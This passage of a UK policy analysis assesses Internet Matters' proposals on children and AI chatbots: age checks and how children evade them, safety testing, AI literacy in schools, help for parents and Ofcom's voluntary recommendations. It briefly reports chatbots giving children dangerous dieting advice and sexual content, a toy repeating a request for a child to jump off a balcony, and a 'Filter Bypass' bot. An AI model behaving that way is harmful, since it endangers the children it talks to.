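The sexual content rules address the charity's most alarming test results fairly directly, although much depends on how they are drafted. A 15-year-old may have good reasons to ask a chatbot about sex, and a company afraid of a fine might block sex education along with explicit material. Mandatory breaks may help a child who talks to a companion chatbot for hours, but they address the test results less well because a chatbot can give dangerous dieting advice in its first reply. The medical devices regulator already covers chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, but a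 general chatbot that answers the same questions without making such a claim would probably fall outside its remit.

Internet Matters (2026) had asked for much more in its response to the consultation that May. It wanted the children's safety duties to cover every chatbot, and it wanted companies to have to justify minimum ages by risk and enforce them. Companion chatbots would probably have a higher minimum age than a limited search or homework tool. It also wanted restrictions on features that pose greater risks to children, including simulated friendship, memory that lasts between conversations, personal advice on sensitive subjects, and tools for making and sharing chatbots. This position was stricter than the charity's position in July 2025, when it put more weight on redesigning chatbots than on keeping children away from parts of them. But its evidence on chatbots still came largely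 from the 2025 report, which predates the companies' changes.

The government adopted the charity's position on sexual role-play. By requiring breaks, it also adopted part of the charity's position on long conversations. It did not restrict simulated friendship, even though 80% of those who answered the full consultation saw particular risks in it. Respondents chose to take part, so that figure does not measure public opinion, but it shows that DSIT had heard the concern. The government's chatbot measures also did not require signposting, graduated filters or parental controls.

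They also did not require safety testing before release, the closest legal equivalent to the charity's proposed pause. Parliamentarians have since pressed for something similar. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 52 MPs and peers called for AI chatbot toys to come off sale until they are proven safe. One toy had reportedly repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. That month the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed evidence of safety before release among ten gaps in the regulation of advanced AI, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The toy campaign is narrower than what Internet Matters asked for, and the committee was concerned with the most capable AI models rather than with children. Testing would be useful in both cases, but here too failures can be rare, so a regulator would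 need to specify how many times testers ask each question and how many bad answers are too many.

### Privacy, evasion and lost benefits

To keep children out, a chatbot company has to check adults too, and it may then hold proof of someone's identity alongside a record of their most private conversations. Internet Matters found that 43% of parents and 31% of children worried about privacy in age checks. Inferring age from behaviour avoids collecting documents but requires the company to study how people use the chatbot, which many would find no less intrusive.

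The charity replies that companies should collect as little data as possible, delete it quickly, offer more than one method and let people challenge mistakes. A digital ID service can help by confirming that a user is over 18 without passing on a name. The charity also found that 80% of parents thought adults should complete age checks more often if it helped children get age-appropriate services. That figure probably overstates how willing parents would be in practice, because the question mentioned the benefit to children but not the risk of a data breach. Some people would also struggle to pass the checks because they lack photo ID. Stanciuc reports Ofcom's estimate that about 94% of 16 and 17-year-olds have it.

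Most of the evidence on evasion comes from Internet Matters. Its 2025 report acknowledged that children would probably keep finding ways around filters, and that restrictions can push them towards smaller, unmoderated services. It also found a chatbot on character.ai called "Filter Bypass" with more than 180,000 interactions. In a later survey, in autumn 2025, 32% of children said they had got past an age check in about the previous two months. Kendall also acknowledged that "No ban can ever be entirely watertight" when she wrote to Ofcom about the social media ban in her *June progress statement* (2026).

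The most common way children got around age checks was a false date of birth (13%), followed by someone else's login (9%), someone else's device (8%) and a VPN, which hides a user's location (7%). A false date of birth defeats only checks that rely on users to state their own age, so the popularity of this method is a reason to use better checks. Borrowed logins are harder to stop because the account belongs to an adult. Inferring age from behaviour might reveal that a child is using the account, which is one reason to keep that method alongside an identity check, despite Ofcom's warning about relying on it.

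The hardest objection to answer is that restrictions could take away chatbots that children find useful. Among chatbot users aged 15 to 17, 47% had used one for schoolwork, and some children ask a chatbot things they are too embarrassed to ask an adult. A child with nobody else to talk to may lose something real when a company closes a companion chatbot, even if it was a poor substitute for a friend. Internet Matters responds to this concern by recommending that companies restrict the riskiest features and leave homework and search tools open to younger children, which is better than a general ban. But this doesn't settle what a lonely 14-year-old should do when the chatbot is switched off. For that child, the charity's modest request for a link to a helpline may matter as much as any age check.

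## AI literacy in schools and guidance for parents

Some children will always get past an age check, and every child loses that protection at 18. Internet Matters therefore also wanted children to learn to judge a chatbot's answers for themselves, with help from teachers and parents who understood the technology.

Internet Matters wanted AI literacy taught at all four key stages of schooling in England, from age 5 to 16. Lessons would cover what chatbots are, how to use them well, and their ethical and environmental drawbacks. The charity also wanted schools to get guidance, training and materials, and the Department for Education to identify safe classroom tools, perhaps through a certification scheme. The government would reach parents through schools and through websites such as the charity's own.

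### What children had heard at school

In Internet Matters' survey, 57% of children had talked about AI with a teacher or their school, but it is unclear how many had done so more than once. The executive summary describes this group as 18% of the 57%, which would be about 10% of all children. The main text and the charity's later evidence to Ofcom give the two percentages side by side, as if both were shares of all children. The charity never states the base for the 18%, but the second reading is likelier because the charity has used it twice. On either reading, at least four in five children could recall no more than one conversation.

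Among children in households earning £10,000 to £50,000, 48% had discussed AI at school, compared with 64% of those in households earning more. Internet Matters does not give the size of either group, but if each had 500 children, the margin of error on the 16-point gap would be about 6 points. The gap is very probably real, though its cause is uncertain. The charity cites research by the Digital Poverty Alliance, a campaign group, which found that private schools have better access to AI software and training. The survey question is a crude measure of teaching, because a warning not to cheat counts as much as a lesson on how chatbots work.

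In the focus groups, a 16-year-old boy said his English teacher disliked chatbots because pupils would use them to write essays, while his computing and science teachers encouraged pupils to use them for explanations. Both views may be right, because pupils lose practice when a chatbot writes their essays but may learn something from a clear explanation. But he needed to know which uses each teacher allowed, and why. A 17-year-old girl had signed a form promising not to pass off AI work as her own in coursework. Another boy said his teachers had never mentioned AI. None of the 27 teenagers reported discussing bias in AI models or AI's environmental impact at school.

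The teenagers generally wanted schools to teach them about AI. One suggested starting in about Year 9, at 13 or 14, which would be late, since more than half of 9 to 11-year-olds have already used a chatbot.

### How many parents had talked about accuracy

In its press release, Internet Matters contrasted the 62% of parents who worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information with the "only 34%" who had talked to their child about how to judge whether it was truthful. The first figure is a share of all 2,000 parents in the survey. The second is a share of the 1,146 who had talked to their child about AI at least once. The charity kept that condition in its executive summary but dropped it in the press release and in part of the main text. As a share of all the parents, the figure is much lower:

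0.34 × 1,146 ≈ 390 parents

390 / 2,000 ≈ 0.195

That is a little over 19%. The mistake made the charity's case look weaker than it was. About 1,240 parents were worried about accuracy and 390 parents had discussed it, so at least 850 of the worried parents, or 69%, had not.

The corrected figure of 19% comes from a sample that included parents of children as young as three. Few parents of children that young would have had reason to discuss a chatbot's reliability, so the share among parents of teenagers is probably higher. The age difference may also explain why 78% of children aged 9 to 17 said their parents had spoken to them about AI, while only 57% of parents said they had.

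Parents who had talked to their children about AI were most likely to have explained that it is not a real person (51%). Fewer had discussed rules for using it (37%) or the risks to the child (31%). Some parents knew too little about AI to give advice. A 16-year-old boy said his parents had asked him what chatbots could do because they "had no clue".

The charity advised parents to use chatbots with their children, so that both could learn at the same time. This suits a nine-year-old with a homework question better than a 15-year-old who wants to ask about sex. In its tests, the charity found some of the worst answers in private conversations like the 15-year-old's.

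### The new curriculum

Ministers were considering more media literacy in schools before Internet Matters published its report. In May 2025 a minister told the Lords that the interim report of the Curriculum and Assessment Review, an independent review of what schools in England teach, had called for "a renewed focus on digital and media literacy" (Westminster Brief, *Young People's Media Literacy*, 2025). The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on media literacy in July, the same month as Internet Matters. Parent Zone said the committee's report included many of its own long-standing requests (*The House of Lords report on media literacy*, 2025). Since so many people were asking for much the same thing, there is no good reason to credit Internet Matters with what followed.

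The review, led by the education professor Becky Francis, published its final report in November 2025, and the government replied the same day. It plans to make citizenship compulsory in primary schools and to embed media literacy across subjects. In its July 2026 response on children's online lives, DSIT said English and history lessons would do more to teach pupils to analyse sources and spot bias, while computing would cover AI, data science and bias in technology. These plans are close to what the charity asked for. The detail of the new curriculum, due from 2027, will determine whether six-year-olds learn anything about chatbots.

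Schools will not start teaching the new national curriculum until September 2028. By then, every teenager in Internet Matters' focus groups should have finished Year 11, the last year it covers.

An earlier change took effect in September 2026, when new guidance on relationships, sex and health education began requiring schools in England to help pupils think critically about AI, including chatbots, and to teach them about deepfakes and misinformation. These lessons may address the charity's concerns about children turning to chatbots for friendship and advice better than computing lessons do, because a child who confides in a chatbot may already understand how it works. The Department for Education published the guidance within days of the charity's report, too soon for the report to have prompted it.

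### Guidance, training and safe tools

Some of what Internet Matters wanted from the Department for Education already existed in July 2025. The Department had a policy paper on generative AI that let schools set their own rules on pupils' use. Schools can therefore suit their rules to their pupils, but the rules will almost inevitably differ between schools. Differences within a school are easier to fix, and the charity's suggestion that schools explain their AI policies to children and families would take few resources.

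The Department has been much firmer about mobile phones. In June 2026 it made its guidance on them statutory, so schools must follow it unless they have a legally justifiable reason not to. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, will check phone policies at every inspection.

The government had also published teacher training materials on the uses of generative AI in education, and Internet Matters cited one of the modules in its report. But teachers who can use a chatbot to plan lessons may not know how to teach children when to doubt a chatbot's answers.

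The Department came closest to meeting the request on classroom tools. In January 2025 it set out its expectations for generative AI products used in schools, including filtering, monitoring and data protection. A year later it revised these into product safety standards and added material on emotional dependence and manipulation. The charity had in mind a list of approved tools, whereas the standards describe a safe product. Each school therefore still has to judge whether a particular product meets them, which is a lot to ask of a small primary school.

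Internet Matters was still asking for training and resources on 6 October 2026, when it and about 60 other organisations and individuals wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to the education and culture secretaries. In Internet Matters' *Joint letter on children's media literacy* (2026), they asked for fully funded training for teachers and support staff, free resources that schools can adapt for children with special educational needs, and a national framework setting out what children should know at each stage. They said that help for schools could not wait until September 2028.

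The signatories wanted the framework to favour basic skills over a growing checklist of platforms and harms. This is a sensible refinement of the 2025 recommendations, since the chatbots a six-year-old learns about in 2028 may be gone by the time she is 16.

The national curriculum, the guidance on relationships and sex education, and the Department's AI guidance and product standards all apply only in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. Internet Matters surveyed children across the UK but addressed its detailed requests on schools to the Department, which is responsible only for schools in England. Keep SMART on AI, a non-government initiative involving the NSPCC and several schools, planned to send resources to schools across the UK in autumn 2026.

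### Help for parents

In July 2026 DSIT promised parents more advice on using AI critically and managing its risks. It planned to add chatbot resources to its Kids Online Safety Hub, a government website for families, and to build on its media literacy campaign "You Won't Know Until You Ask". It also aimed to double its spending on such campaigns. According to DSIT, an evaluation found that the first campaign had made parents more aware of online harms and improved their conversations with children, but the department gave no figures. The chatbot resources are closer to what Internet Matters requested, since the campaign covered online safety in general.

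*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported on 22 July that the government was facing questions about funding and strategy after deciding to disband DSIT. Responsibility for both media literacy and online safety is moving to the culture secretary. Having one minister in charge of both could help, but that minister's department will have to find the money for a campaign budget that another department promised to double.

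DSIT also wanted its hub to be the "central source" of practical support for parents, a role Internet Matters might have hoped to share. The charity has an interest in how government reaches parents. It makes educational material with companies including Samsung and EE, and in evidence to Ofcom it proposed a published list of preferred expert providers, which it would presumably expect to be on. It told Ofcom that 42% of parents who had visited its website said they talked to their child about online safety more often as a result. But parents who visit the site are probably keener than most to have those conversations, and a survey of visitors cannot show what they would have done without it.

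### Ofcom's advice to companies

In September 2025, Ofcom consulted on ten media literacy recommendations for online services and broadcasters. The draft covered chatbots and AI character apps. Ofcom could include them because its duty to promote media literacy comes from the Communications Act 2003 and extends beyond the services that the Online Safety Act regulates.

In its *Consultation response form*, Internet Matters asked Ofcom to say that generative AI services should build in media literacy early, not just that they were "well-placed" to do so. It also wanted Ofcom to include AI tools made for education, and to discourage companies from offering parental controls that a child can avoid by using the chatbot without logging in, as ChatGPT allowed. It objected that a recommendation about helping people assess the credibility of information applied only to broadcasters and streaming services,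 when many children get their news from social media.

The charity's most ambitious request was for Ofcom to ask the government to make the recommendations legally binding, at least for "categorised" services, which are larger services with extra duties under the Online Safety Act. Covering only those services would have done little about chatbots. Only user-to-user and search services can be categorised, so a companion app such as Replika would probably not have been covered.

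Ofcom published its decision on 24 June 2026. *How to Promote Media Literacy* (2026) keeps the recommendations non-binding, which Ofcom says will let companies experiment and find out what works. Ofcom appears to have accepted the charity's point about social media, since recommendations 7 to 10 now apply to every service in scope. The disability charity Mencap and academics at the London School of Economics had asked for the same change.

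Ofcom expects companies to adopt the recommendations but cannot require them to. It will report on how many have done so before it revises the recommendations in 2029 (Cooke, *Ofcom's new 10 Media Literacy Recommendations for service providers*). *UK Ofcom threatens to tell govt if media literacy guidance doesn't yield* (Figueiredo and Lauwereys, 2026) reports that Ofcom has said it will raise the matter with government if companies make too little progress, and that a parliamentary committee concluded in July 2025 that Ofcom's voluntary approach had not driven meaningful change. The law firm Wiggin, in *Media Literacy*, sees signs that government may eventually impose duties. Until it does, a chatbot company that ignores the recommendations risks little more than bad publicity.

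### Whether literacy shifts the burden to families

Critics of media literacy worry that if schools teach children to spot a chatbot's bad answers, the company that makes the chatbot will have less reason to fix them, and children who are misled may be blamed instead of the company.

*The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026) makes a similar argument about labels on AI-generated content. At seven events the government held for young people, participants' most consistent practical demand was mandatory labelling, and they also asked for AI literacy in the curriculum. The government promised lessons on deepfakes but did not mention labelling. When the Lords debated AI, screen use and social media on 22 October 2026, seven of the 23 speakers pressed for media or AI literacy, by Illingworth's count, and none called for labels. Illingworth concludes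 that the duty goes back "to the child and the classroom". His criticism is more persuasive because he promotes an AI literacy curriculum of his own.

Internet Matters has answered that children need both regulation and media literacy. Its 2025 report put demands on companies ahead of those on schools and parents. In the October letter, Internet Matters and its co-signatories wrote that media literacy "cannot compensate for weak online safety regulation". They argued that children will still meet risks on services a ban does not cover, and that those who get round a ban may be afraid to tell an adult what they have seen. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, was one of the signatories. Companies give up little by supporting better lessons, so its signature is not much evidence that they accept stronger regulation.

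The charity's recommendation is right in principle, but AI literacy helps much more with some risks than others. A pupil who has learned that chatbots invent facts can check a date in a history essay, but a lonely child may know that a chatbot is not a person and still come to depend on it. The product's design probably matters more for that child than anything a teacher says.

It is also uncertain how much AI lessons change what children do. Internet Matters measured whether children had had conversations about AI, not whether those conversations made them more careful. It also asked the same children whether they had concerns about following a chatbot's advice, so it could check whether those who had discussed AI at school were warier than the rest. That would not prove that the lessons worked, because schools that talk about AI may differ in other ways. A fairer test would be to introduce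 lessons in some schools a term before others and compare how well pupils spot a chatbot's mistakes. The Department for Education has time to run such a test, because the new curriculum does not start for two years.
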